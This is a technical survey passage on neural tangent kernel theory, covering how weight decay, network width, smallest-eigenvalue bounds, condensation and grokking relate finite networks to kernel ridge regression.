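Penalising only one layer is less effective. The kernel is a sum of L parts, one for each layer's gradient, and each part depends on the size of every layer's weights except its own. If only one layer's weights decay, that layer's part stays the same size and all the others fall as e^(−2λt). Training then approaches ridge regression with that part alone. In the two-layer example, the eigenvalue for (1, −1) would drop from 1.06 to 0.39 if the penalty applied only to the output weights, and to 0.67 if only to the hidden weights.

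One could also keep plain decay and scale up the loss as the weights shrink. The update rule of Hu and colleagues already has separate step sizes for the loss and the penalty. Increasing the loss step size in proportion to e^(2(1−1/L)λt) cancels the shrinkage in the equation above and restores the kernel ridge flow. This works only while the learned part of the weights is small compared with what remains of the initial part, and nobody appears to have proved a theorem for this method.

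### Noisy labels in deep networks

The strongest published guarantee for penalised deep ReLU networks concerns noisy labels. Suh, Ko and Huo (2022), in *A Non-Parametric Regression Viewpoint*, assume that the network is heavily overparametrised and that the true function lies in the function space of its tangent kernel. They prove that plain gradient descent without carefully chosen early stopping does not recover the true function, since its average squared error stays above a positive constant. They also prove that gradient descent with an l2 penalty reaches the minimax optimal rate without early stopping. Hu and colleagues had shown similar results for one hidden layer.

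Suh and colleagues describe their rate as faster than the n^(-1/2) of earlier work. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the optimal exponent depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, which depends mainly on the kernel's shape at small angles. The recursion shows that the deep kernel drops in proportion to θ near θ = 0, as the two-layer kernel does, and that only the constant changes with L. For such inputs, the optimal rate should therefore be n^(−d/(2d−1)) at any depth, which is faster than n^(-1/2), and a deeper network would improve the constant at most.

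Suh and Cheng summarise the result as showing that deep networks, like shallow ones, require an l2 penalty to reach the optimal rate. That is slightly too strong, because the negative result leaves open whether plain gradient descent could also reach that rate if stopped at the right time.

The guarantee also concerns the distance to the true function rather than to the ridge predictions under plain weight decay. The optimal rate requires a strong ridge, and Hu and colleagues train until the initial weights have almost vanished, which is harmless in their two-layer network. If the initial weights of a deep network fell to one per cent of their size, the kernel would fall to 10^(-4) of its size with two trained layers and to 10^(-16) with five. The two-layer method therefore does not extend to plain decay on every layer. A deep network can stay close to its initial kernel under such a strong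 ridge only if the penalty or the update rule preserves the size of the weights, as an anchored penalty does.

### What decay on several layers favours

Kernel ridge regression charges for a function by its squared kernel norm. Weight decay on several layers charges in a different way, which a single chain of units illustrates. Suppose that a signal passes through L weights, one per layer, and that their product is c. The cheapest way to produce c is to give all the weights the same size, and the sum of their squares is then

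L |c|^(2/L).

The minimum l2 penalty for a chain of strength c is c² with one trained layer, as in ridge regression, 2|c| with two, and 5|c|^0.4 with five. With one trained layer, splitting the chain into two of strength c/2 halves the penalty, so the penalty favours spreading the strength over many units. With two layers, splitting doesn't change the penalty. With five, it raises the penalty by about half, so the penalty favours networks that use few chains.

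This preference can be an advantage. In *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, Zhang and Wang (2022) conclude that deep networks with weight decay are more powerful than kernel methods. Suh and Cheng report that Wei and colleagues found a simple function that shows the gap for two-layer networks. The inputs have d coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. Learning it with the tangent kernel takes on the order of d times as many examples as with a regularised network. So although a strong penalty on all layers breaks the equivalence with ridge regression, it can let the network learn some functions from fewer examples.

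### Other architectures

The degree in the trained weights also indicates which other architectures could match ridge regression when trained with a penalty. A convolutional network without biases is homogeneous of degree L, like a fully connected one, so its kernel shrinks in the same way under plain weight decay. Lee and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to convolutional networks and to stochastic gradient descent, but leave the proofs for later work. In a residual network, a skip connection carries the signal past some of the trained layers, so the output is a sum of terms with different degrees. These terms decay at different rates, and dividing λ by a single number cannot make them match a ridge term.

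Graph neural networks, which take a graph with a feature vector at each node as input, are a more favourable case. Qin, Song and Sun (2023), in *Is Solving Graph Neural Tangent Kernel Equivalent to Training Graph Neural Network?*, analyse a network that adds up the features of each node's neighbours, applies one layer of ReLU units and sums the results over all nodes with fixed output signs. At each node, this is the two-layer network applied to the sum of the neighbours' features. The kernel between two graphs is the sum of the two-layer kernel over all pairs of nodes, one from each graph.

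Qin and colleagues prove that the trained network's prediction for a new graph is within ε of the kernel prediction. For graphs with N nodes, the sufficient width grows as N² and the training time as N⁴, each multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities. Training takes this long because the output multiplier κ shrinks as 1/N². They also define a tangent kernel for predicting node labels and prove a similar equivalence for it, both when the whole graph is visible during training and when the test nodes are hidden.

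Their training objectives contain no l2 penalty, so the trained networks match ordinary kernel regression. But only one layer is trained, and the output is homogeneous of degree one in that layer's weights. Weight decay would therefore shrink every prediction at the rate λ without shrinking the kernel, and the arguments for the two-layer network should carry over. The condition that Λ0 is positive is harder to satisfy than for ordinary inputs, because two nodes with the same neighbours have the same input to the ReLU layer even if their own features differ. Λ0 is then zero for the node-level kernel.

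## Sharper estimates of the width

Lee and colleagues prove that about n^4 d/(Λ0^4 ε) hidden units are enough to match ridge regression on the training inputs, but a network may need far fewer. Λ0 varies greatly between data sets, and some of the formula's other factors come from the proof method. Later work has brought the width known to be sufficient close to the minimum for the kernel before training, but a wide gap remains between the two for training itself.

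### How small Λ0 gets

A single pair of inputs at a small angle θ limits Λ0 to about θ/(2π), however well separated the other inputs are, because the smallest eigenvalue of H cannot exceed that of the 2 × 2 submatrix for any pair of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same argument to bound the smallest eigenvalue by the distance between the two closest inputs.

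A lower bound must account for all the inputs at once. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, prove one for networks with both layers trained and any inputs of length one. If every input is at least δ away from every other input and that other input's opposite, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithmic factors. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, report a sharper bound by Zhao Song for the part of the kernel that comes from the hidden weights. If the angle between every two inputs lies between θ and π − θ, Λ0 is at least of order θ/√(log n), and some data sets attain this order.

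The argument uses the power series of the kernel. With ρ = x·z,

K(x, z) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ^4/(12π) + …

All coefficients are positive, and for each power the matrix of values has no negative eigenvalue. Dropping terms can therefore only lower the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose we keep only the powers from N upwards. On the diagonal, where ρ = 1, their coefficients add up to about 0.13/√N. Elsewhere each term is smaller by a factor of at least (cos θ)^N. If N is about 2 log(2n)/θ², the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to at most half the diagonal entry, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least the other half. This gives

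Λ0 ≥ 0.045 θ/√(log 2n), approximately.

For 100 inputs, this is about an eighth of the upper bound θ/(2π).

If n inputs are spread uniformly at random over a sphere, the closest pair is about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that the smallest eigenvalue lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. With the sharper lower bound, Λ0 scales as n^(−2/(d−1)).

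In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly at right angles, and Λ0 stops shrinking. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks of any fixed depth and a broad class of random data, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) finds the exact limit of Λ0 for one trained hidden layer. The limit is 1/4 when n lies between d and d², and 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, when n lies between d² and d³, provided that n is not too close to the ends of these ranges. The first value follows from the power series. The linear term has rank d, so it adds nothing in some of the n directions, while the higher powers contribute 1/4 on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere.

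Substituting these values into Lee and colleagues' formulas, with ε fixed, gives the following growth with n.

| Random inputs | Λ0 | Width for the training inputs | Width for a test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| n between d and d² | 1/4 | n^4 d | n^10 d |
| In ten dimensions | n^(−2/9) | n^4.9 | n^12.2 |
| In three dimensions | n^(−1) | n^8 | n^20 |
| On a circle | n^(−2) | n^12 | n^30 |

The closest two of 100 random points on an ordinary sphere are typically about 1.6 degrees apart, so Λ0 is at most about 0.005. With ε = 0.1, the formula for the training inputs then gives at least 5 × 10^18 units, compared with 10^14 in the running example, which has 100 inputs in ten dimensions and Λ0 = 0.1. Because Λ0 never exceeds 1/2, the formula gives at least 16 n^4 d/ε units for any data, or 1.6 × 10^11 for 100 inputs in ten dimensions with the same ε.

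### Three requirements

The published widths have to meet three requirements: H(0) must be well conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is at least a fixed fraction of Λ0; gradient descent must fit the data; and the trained network must make the same predictions as kernel ridge regression. The most demanding requirement determines the width, and narrower networks can meet the others. The table omits constants and logarithms from the widths, and ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j.

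| Requirement | Earlier width | Best width | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(0) is well conditioned | n²/Λ0² | ‖X‖²/Λ0 | 10^6, now 170 |
| Training without a penalty fits the labels | n^4/Λ0^4 | n²/Λ0² | 10^12, now 10^6 |
| One test prediction matches ridge regression | n^10 d/(ε^6 Λ0^10) | n³/(εΛ0³) or n²/(ε²Λ0²), whichever is larger | 10^37, now 10^10 |

The best widths in the last two rows require mirrored pairs of hidden units with long initial weights. The width for a test prediction comes from the calculation based on Lee and colleagues' lemmas, not from a published theorem, and it still requires their upper limit on λ.

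### A well-conditioned kernel before training

The older estimate of n²/Λ0² comes from bounding the kernel entries one at a time. A sharper estimate comes from bounding the whole matrix at once with matrix concentration, which also gave the feature counts for leverage scores. Each unit contributes the matrix of inner products restricted to the inputs for which it is on, and the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at most ‖X‖². The matrix Chernoff inequality, a tail bound for sums of random matrices, then shows that about (‖X‖²/Λ0) log(n/δ) units are enough. Karhadkar and colleagues use this argument with their own lower bound in place of Λ0.

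For identical inputs ‖X‖² equals n, but for random inputs it is about n/d when n is much larger than d. In the random case, the number of trained weights, md, needs to be only about n/Λ0. In the running example ‖X‖² is about 17, which gives the 170 units in the table, or about 1,600 if we include the logarithm for δ = 0.01.

This width is close to the minimum. The rank of H(0) is at most md, so the kernel matrix is always singular if the network has fewer than n/d units. Two inputs at a small angle θ impose another limit, because a random unit is on for exactly one of them with probability θ/π. If no unit separates them, and half the units are on for both, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is about θ²/4 instead of θ/(2π). At one degree, this is 37 times too small. A network needs about 830 units to have a 99 per cent chance of at least one separating unit at this angle, and in general about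 (π/θ) log(1/δ) units for a probability of 1 − δ. For a single close pair, the upper bound ‖X‖²/Λ0 is about 4π/θ, which matches this lower limit up to a constant and the logarithmic factor.

Width estimates for deep networks improved in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues note that bounding the kernel entry by entry would require about n⁴ units in every layer, and that a better rate of convergence might reduce this to n². They instead prove that a single layer of about n units, anywhere in the network, is enough, and that the other layers can be much narrower. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) also obtained widths linear in n. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) needed only about √n units per layer, so that the number of weights between the last two hidden layers is about n, the fewest possible. Their result requires a smooth activation function and an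 input dimension of at least about √n. To keep the features of all layers well conditioned, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) uses about n/λ1 units in every layer, where λ1 is the smallest eigenvalue for the first layer's features.

Becchetti and colleagues study a network with a frozen random hidden layer and trained output weights. They prove that about n/θ units are enough for the features to have full rank, so some choice of output weights fits any labels exactly. The previous bound for on/off features grew exponentially with n. Their proof adds units one at a time and shows that each adds a direction not covered by the earlier units with probability of order θ. Full rank still permits eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero, so their bound for a well-conditioned ReLU layer is much larger, about n/θ³. They used the language models GPT-5.6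 Sol and GPT-6 for parts of the argument, including its extension from on/off units to ReLU and similar activation functions.

### Fitting the labels

Once training starts, the network must be wide enough to keep the kernel stable, and the known bounds on that width are much larger. The proofs allow for the worst case, in which the labels lie entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ0 and the weights must move by about n/(√m Λ0) to fit them. Real labels rarely lie along that eigenvector alone.

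Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The loss fell quickly, but the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue barely decreased. In five-layer networks trained on the whole data set, they found that the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the few largest eigenvalues. They attribute this to similar inputs having similar labels. If two inputs at angle θ have labels that differ by at most a constant multiple of θ, both the smallest eigenvalue and the label component along its eigenvector are of order θ.

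This alignment would reduce the required width, although Marreddy and Liu do not calculate by how much. Suppose the labels are ±1 and their squared components equal cμ_i² along every eigenvector of H. The squares add up to n and the eigenvalues to n/2, so c is at most 4. The coefficients H^(-1)Y then have length √(cn), which is at most 2√n, instead of up to √n/Λ0. If the network's output starts at zero, each weight vector moves by at most about 2n/√m. The flips must still change the kernel by less than about Λ0, so the required width for ordinary initial weights falls from n^4/Λ0^4 to n^4/Λ0². In the running example this is 10^10 instead of 10^12. Label noise would undo this reduction, because it has components of similar size along all eigenvectors.

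For classification, the margin γ between the classes measures how well the labels fit the kernel. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) obtains a width of about L^16 d/γ^8 for L layers. The explicit dependence on the sample size n is only logarithmic, but γ may also depend on n. For arbitrary labels, the smallest eigenvalue guarantees a margin of only √(Λ0/n), which makes 1/γ^8 equal to n^4/Λ0^4 again. The bound is an improvement when the margin stays large as the data set grows. For two layers and paired initial weights, the best bound scales as 1/γ², which is n/Λ0 at the same minimum margin.

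### A machine-checked proof

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove convergence for an unpenalised two-layer network with hyperbolic tangent units. Both layers are trained, starting from mirrored pairs of units. If the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the network's kernel is positive and the width exceeds explicit thresholds, the gradient flow exists, is unique, and reduces the squared training error at least as fast as e^(−λ0 t/2). Proving that the flow exists, which informal proofs usually assume, took substantial work, as did resolving the circular dependence between the movement of the weights and the training error.

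Because every constant is explicit, Zhu can calculate the widths without the usual "up to constants".

| Random inputs | Estimated λ0 | Width for an accurate initial kernel | Width for a stable kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in eight dimensions | 0.048 to 0.066 | about 2 × 10^8 | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10^15 |
| 32 in sixteen dimensions | 0.054 to 0.086 | 4 to 9 × 10^8 | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10^16 |

The width required for stability grows as n^4/λ0^4, as in the informal proofs. A network wide enough to meet this requirement for 16 inputs would have more than 10^16 weights.

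Writing the proof for a computer also showed that the estimate for the initial kernel was looser than necessary. The standard argument bounds the variance of the random matrices by the square of their largest possible size. Using their average square instead reduces the estimated width for this step by a factor of 36 to 53 for 16 inputs, and 94 to 121 for 32. This method was already known, and the checked convergence theorem does not yet use it. It would barely change the final width, because stability requires millions of times more units than this step.

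Formal checking is useful for results of this kind. Zhu's first submission assumed a bound on how far the weights move, which the final version proves. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the proofs of two lemmas after publication, which did not affect their main results.

### Matching ridge regression on average

Montanari and Zhong come closest to the minimum width for predictions at new inputs. They study the linearised two-layer network, in which the hidden units keep their initial activation patterns and ridge regression fits the md weights on the resulting features. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, which we can rescale to radius one, and the initial weight vectors have random directions. The labels are f*(x) plus independent noise, where f* can be any function with a finite average square. Both n and d are large, and n is at least of order d and at most a fixed power of d, but not close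 to d², d³ or any higher integer power.

If md exceeds n by a power of log(md), the test error differs from that of ridge regression with the infinitely wide kernel by at most about

τ² √(n/(md)),

up to logarithms, where τ² is the average squared size of f* plus the noise variance. The result holds for every λ ≥ 0, including a ridge that changes the fit substantially. For 10,000 inputs in 784 dimensions, about 1,300 units make the bound a tenth of τ², if we ignore the logarithms. With Λ0 = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, the formula of Lee and colleagues for the training inputs alone gives 2 × 10^22.

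Much of this difference comes from the random inputs. In high dimensions they keep the smallest eigenvalue constant and ‖X‖² close to n/d, so matrix concentration gives a relative kernel error of about √(n/(md)). Montanari and Zhong also compare only the two predictors' average errors over test inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues bound the error at one arbitrary input. Two predictors can have the same average error without agreeing at each input.

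Linearisation matters at least as much, because it prevents hidden units from switching on or off during training. To connect their result to gradient descent, Montanari and Zhong rely on other work showing that a trained network stays near its linearisation if the initial weights are suitably scaled. Their theorem therefore shows how many units are needed to make the kernel good enough, but not how many are needed to keep it fixed during training.

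Bounding the kernel at every possible input also requires a wider network. For deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* proves that the initial kernel differs from its limit by at most about √L m^(−1/6) anywhere on the sphere, plus a term that shrinks faster. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a million times as many units, compared with a hundred times as many for a single kernel value of a two-layer network.

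### The ridge that the kernel adds itself

Montanari and Zhong also show that the kernel acts as if it had an extra ridge. When n is between d and d², the kernel matrix is approximately

H ≈ (1/4) XXᵀ + (1/4) I,

where the rows of X are the inputs, apart from a small constant added to every entry. The term (1/4)I comes from the powers ρ² and higher. It enters the system (H + λI)α = Y just as λ does. At a new input, however, the kernel values contain almost nothing of these higher powers, because the new input is nearly at right angles to all the training inputs. The prediction is therefore close to that of linear regression with a ridge of λ + 1/4. Without a penalty, the network fits every training label exactly, yet away from the training data it behaves like a regularised linear model.

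With more data, the equivalent model is a polynomial of higher degree. With between d² and d³ inputs, it is a quadratic with a ridge of λ + 0.09. However wide the network is, it cannot learn components of f* of higher degree than this polynomial.

An explicit penalty of 0.1 thus raises the effective ridge only from 0.25 to 0.35, and it may not reduce the test error. One of Montanari and Zhong's experiments has 4,000 inputs in 500 dimensions, a linear target of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25. For these data, their asymptotic formulas give a squared test error of 0.043 with no penalty and 0.053 with λ = 0.1. The best total ridge would be about 0.06, below the 0.25 that the kernel adds by itself. For a linear target in this setting, an explicit penalty lowers the test error only if the noise has a larger variance than the target.

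Hu, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training to convergence without a penalty fails on noisy labels. The results differ because they keep the dimension d fixed as the sample size n grows, whereas in Montanari and Zhong's setting d grows with n, and the error due to noise falls roughly as d/n.

### Measured gaps between finite networks and their kernels

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, with labels 1 and −1 and λ = 0.1, the infinitely wide kernel predicts 0.77 at the first input. If the kernel of a network with m units stayed at its random initial value, the prediction would vary around 0.77 with a standard deviation of about 0.15/√m, which is 0.015 with 100 units and 0.0015 with 10,000. At a fixed penalty, halving this error takes four times as many units. With independent random units, the width must therefore be proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, unless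 errors made during training happen to cancel this one.

Montanari and Zhong measured the effect of width in simulations with 20-dimensional inputs and ReLU units, again with linearised networks and no penalty. The kernel matrix became invertible, and the training error vanished, almost exactly where md passed n. The test error was very large near this point. For each of the three sample sizes they examined closely (46, 444 and 4,304), it then fell quickly as the width grew and levelled off at the error of the infinitely wide kernel. In the experiment with 500-dimensional inputs, networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units had test errors close to those of linear ridge regression with the predicted extra ridge. Montanari and Zhong also trained a real two-layer network on this linear problem and found similar test errors, though only for particular initial weights.

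Test error does not always fall steadily toward its infinite-width value as the network widens. Adlam and Pennington calculated the exact test error of ridge regression with a finite network's kernel when n, d and m grow in proportion. If the output weights are also trained, the error can peak first when the number of parameters is about n and rise again when it is of order n². The second rise occurs because the output weights' part of the kernel has rank at most m, so it reaches full rank only when m is about n. Montanari and Zhong expect that training the output weights would change their results little, because there are few of them compared with the hidden weights. Adlam and Pennington's calculation shows that a small share of the weights can still matter if their part of the kernel is comparable in size to the rest.

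Adlam and Pennington also warn that the kernel formula may not describe a network's predictions late in training unless its width is much larger than the sample size. The convolutional network that beat its infinitely wide kernel on CIFAR-10 fell far short of this condition, with 1,024 channels and 50,000 training images. The width needed for a good initial kernel is therefore a lower limit on the width needed for equivalence, and in practice changes during training can cause most of the gap between the network and the kernel method.

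## What happens when training goes on

The match between the network and kernel ridge regression is temporary. With a fixed λ, the hidden units eventually lose their initial activation patterns, and the time this takes grows only logarithmically with width. The units can then turn towards directions that help fit the labels, and the l2 penalty favours different functions than ridge regression does.

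### What a direction costs

Let S be the sum of all squared hidden weights, which the training objective multiplies by λ/2. Suppose that a fraction α_j of the m units point along the same unit vector v_j and together contribute c_j σ(v_j·x) to the output. The cheapest arrangement gives all of them the sign of c_j and the same length ℓ. Their contribution then has size α_j m ℓ/√m, so ℓ = |c_j|/(α_j √m), and their squared lengths add up to

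α_j m ℓ² = c_j²/α_j.

The width cancels. A function made of several directions costs S = Σ_j c_j²/α_j.

As long as the directions stay fixed at their random initial values, the fractions α_j are constants and S is a weighted sum of squares, as in ridge regression. The squared norm of the tangent kernel has the same form if we group the units by activation pattern. A group that makes up a fraction α of the units and adds the linear function c·x wherever it is active contributes ‖c‖²/α to this squared norm.

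If the units can turn, the fractions can change too. They add up to one, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ|c_j|)² ≤ Σ c_j²/α_j,

with equality when each α_j is proportional to |c_j|. The smallest possible S is therefore (Σ|c_j|)². The sum Σ|c_j|, taken for the cheapest way of writing the function, is called its variation norm.

The variation norm favours functions with few directions. For example, one function might have a single direction with coefficient 1, and another a hundred directions with coefficients of 0.1. If each direction has a fixed one per cent of the units, the penalty is 100 for both functions. If the units can turn, the penalty falls to 1 for the first function and stays at 100 for the second. In three or more dimensions, even a single ReLU unit lies outside the tangent kernel's function space, so its kernel norm is infinite, while its variation norm is 1.

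The fixed output signs change the formula slightly. Half of the units have positive signs and half negative, and a unit cannot move from one group to the other. If the positive coefficients add up to C₊ and the negative ones to C₋ in absolute value, the minimum is 2(C₊² + C₋²). This is at most twice (Σ|c_j|)², and equals it when C₊ = C₋.

### Where training ends in the two-input example

For the two inputs at 60 degrees with labels 1 and −1, the kernel-norm penalty for predicting u and −u is 6u². If the units can turn, the smallest penalty is 5.33u², achieved with two directions. All positive units point 30 degrees beyond the first input, at right angles to the second, and the negative units mirror them. With λ = 0.1, minimising the penalised loss gives u = 0.79, compared with 0.77 for ridge regression.

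Gradient flow from a random start reaches neither value in the long run. After the activation patterns break up, a positive unit that was initially active on the first input turns until it is at right angles to the second. A positive unit that was initially inactive on the first input becomes inactive on both, after which only weight decay acts on it. Half of all units shrink to zero in this way. This leaves a quarter of the units in each of the two directions instead of half, which doubles the value to 10.67u².

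| | Prediction at the first input | Prediction 30 degrees beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Global minimum of the penalised loss | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Limit of gradient flow | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A wide network thus first comes close to 0.77 and later moves to 0.65. Hu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that their network converges to the ridge solution if training never stops. Their setting has many random inputs and a much larger λ, but this example shows that the conjecture cannot hold for every data set.

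### A task that needs fewer examples

The preference for few directions can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. *Regularization Matters: Generalization and Optimization of Neural Nets v.s. their Induced Kernel* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple classification task. Each input has d coordinates, of which only the first two matter. They are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label 1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1, all equally likely. The other d − 2 coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random. The label is x_1² − x_2², which is the product of two coordinates after a rotation by 45 degrees.

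Four hidden units can compute |x_1| − |x_2|, which has the right sign on every input. Wei and colleagues train both layers with logistic loss and a very weak l2 penalty. They prove that the global minimum of this objective has a misclassification rate of at most order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. As the penalty goes to zero, the minimiser attains the largest possible margin for weights of a given total size. The four-unit network guarantees that this margin is at least a value that does not shrink as d grows, and by an existing bound, a large margin implies a low error rate.

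With the tangent kernel, by contrast, the error rate stays above a positive constant until n is of order d². This holds for every function of the form Σ β_i K(x, x_i), so it holds for ridge regression with any λ and any network width.

To prove it, let z stand for the irrelevant coordinates. A correct classifier has positive outputs at (1, 0, z) and (−1, 0, z) and negative outputs at (0, 1, z) and (0, −1, z), so the first pair has a positive sum and the second a negative sum. For a kernel function, the effects of opposite signs nearly cancel, so both sums differ from the same function h(z) by at most order (1/d) Σ|β_i|. Wherever |h(z)| is larger than this bound, the two sums have the same sign, and at least one of the four inputs is misclassified.

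Wei and colleagues then show that |h(z)| is this large for a constant fraction of all z. The quadratic part of h involves about d²/2 products of two coordinates. When the number of examples n is below a small multiple of d², the examples' lists of products are nearly independent, so their contributions to h cannot cancel. The typical size of h is then at least of order √(Σβ_i²), which is no smaller than (1/√n) Σ|β_i|. For n in this range, that exceeds (1/d) Σ|β_i|.

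The penalty formula gives a rough estimate of how many examples it takes for the advantage to begin. In the network with fixed signs, and with inputs scaled to length one, the four-direction solution has a penalty of 16(d − 1) for any number of examples. Fitting n labels with the kernel has a penalty of about 4(n − d) when n is well above d and well below d², because the kernel matrix is then close to (XXᵀ + I)/4. The four-direction solution therefore has the smaller penalty once n exceeds about 5d.

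Wei and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty, starting from the same large random weights. They used 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a network with ten hidden units, and averaged over 20 trials. Both networks fitted the labels within 50 steps. Over 20,000 steps, the unpenalised network changed few of its activation patterns, while the penalised one changed more and reached a larger margin and a higher test accuracy. This supports the mechanism, although the theorem concerns the global minimum, not the result of ordinary training.

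### Reaching the global minimum

In the two-input example, training missed the global minimum because half the units died. Wei and colleagues analyse a form of noisy gradient descent that would prevent this by continually replacing a tiny share of the units with new ones in uniformly random directions.

The proof treats an infinitely wide network as a distribution over hidden units. The loss is convex in this distribution, though not in the weights. If the distribution is not yet optimal, either the loss is falling quickly or adding units in some direction would reduce it. The noise ensures that a few units always point that way, and these grow exponentially because the output is homogeneous of degree two in each unit's weights. The penalised loss comes within ε of its minimum in a time of order d²/ε⁴ times a polynomial in the remaining quantities.

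The theorem requires differentiable hidden units, which excludes the ReLU, and it assumes that the noisy flow has a solution. The replacement rate is also exponentially small in d, so a network of practical width would hardly ever replace a unit. The theorem therefore gives little information about finite networks.

A network trained without an l2 penalty can also outperform kernel methods. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2020) studies Gaussian inputs and a target that is a weighted sum of |v_i·x| over d perpendicular directions v_i. Its version of gradient descent stops updating any unit whose weights exceed a certain length. With a network and a training set of polynomial size, it reaches a squared error of order d^(−1−Q) for a constant Q between 0 and 1/100. Any kernel method with polynomially many examples has a squared error at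 least of order 1/d. The gap is narrow, but the result covers training from random weights at finite width, which the theorem for noisy gradient descent does not.

### Condensation in three stages

In condensation, many hidden units gather around a few directions. This often occurs when the initial weights are small. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) explains how weight decay can also produce it when the initial weights are large and training starts in the kernel regime.

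Training updates all weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network with one-dimensional inputs. The network has no factor 1/√m, and its initial weights have standard deviation m^(−γ) with γ below 1/2. The eigenvalues of the empirical kernel therefore start at order m^(1−2γ), which grows with the width, while λ stays fixed.

In the first stage, the network fits the data. If the inputs are distinct and γ is at least 1/4, Xu and colleagues prove that the size of the training error approaches that of λ(H(0) + λI)^(-1)Y, the error that ridge regression leaves. This takes time of order m^(−(1−2γ)), up to a logarithm, and the relative change in the kernel goes to zero as the width grows. The first stage is therefore another case of the equivalence, with a ridge that becomes negligible in wide networks.

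In the second stage, weight decay shrinks the kernel as e^(−2λt), and the remaining error grows as e^(2λt). The direction of a hidden unit depends on the correlation between this error and the output of a unit pointing in that direction. As the error grows, it pulls units more strongly towards the directions where the correlation is strongest. With n training inputs, the correlation has a local maximum or minimum in at most 4n directions.

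The shrinking stops when the correlation is strong enough to balance weight decay. For a unit whose input and output weights are equally large, this happens when the correlation reaches λ/2. Based on these equations, the second stage should last about log(m^(1−2γ))/(2λ), plus a term that depends on the labels. Its length depends on λ and the width in the same way as in the network with fixed signs.

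In the third stage, the sizes of the units barely change, but their directions converge. If a group of units starts close enough to an attracting direction, and this direction moves slowly enough, the angles between the units shrink exponentially. When the correlation is near λ/2, the angles shrink at a rate close to λ, so condensation takes several multiples of 1/λ.

Only the first stage follows from the initial weights alone. For the second, Xu and colleagues assume the activation patterns stay fixed and the correlations are small compared with λ. For the third, they assume the units are exactly balanced and no unit switches for the rest of training. Weight decay shrinks any imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt), but the theorems do not show that training satisfies the other conditions.

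Their main experiment used four training points, 200 hidden units, λ = 0.001 and a target that is the sum of two ReLU functions. The training error, which excludes the penalty, was near its minimum after about 450 updates, when the units still pointed in many directions. The units' sizes levelled off after about 16,000 updates. By update 80,000, two tight groups of units dominated, and the test error had fallen long after the training error. Without weight decay, the units did not condense from similar initial weights. They did condense without decay when the initial weights were much smaller, but the network took longer to fit the data. For targets with three breakpoints, the units formed more groups than the target required, so condensation does not always recover the simplest description of the target.

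### Weight decay and grokking

Grokking is an improvement in test accuracy that comes well after the network has fitted its training data. A standard example is modular addition, in which a network has to output the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a prime. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* traces the delay to the error that weight decay leaves after the initial fit.

In a network with two trained layers, weight decay alone would shrink the kernel until the fit failed. The paper adds the effect of the remaining error on the kernel. It follows one direction that is useful for the task, along which the kernel has strength μ, the labels have component y and the error is e. Shortly after the initial fit, the error is close to its ridge value, e = 2λy/(μ + 2λ), and the kernel changes at the rate

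dμ/dt = ge − 2λμ.

The coefficient g measures how much correcting the error strengthens the kernel in the same direction. If g is positive and constant, μ approaches √(λ² + gy) − λ. μ decays to zero in directions where the labels have no component.

Both terms on the right are proportional to λ, so these changes take a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) updates with step size η. If the network generalises only once μ reaches a threshold μ_c, λ must be below (gy − μ_c²)/(2μ_c). A stronger penalty keeps μ below the threshold permanently, and an even stronger one prevents the network from fitting the training data.

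The theorem on the ridge error for a fixed kernel applies to the network, whereas the limit of μ is proved for the reduced model, which assumes that g is positive and roughly constant and that other directions have little influence.

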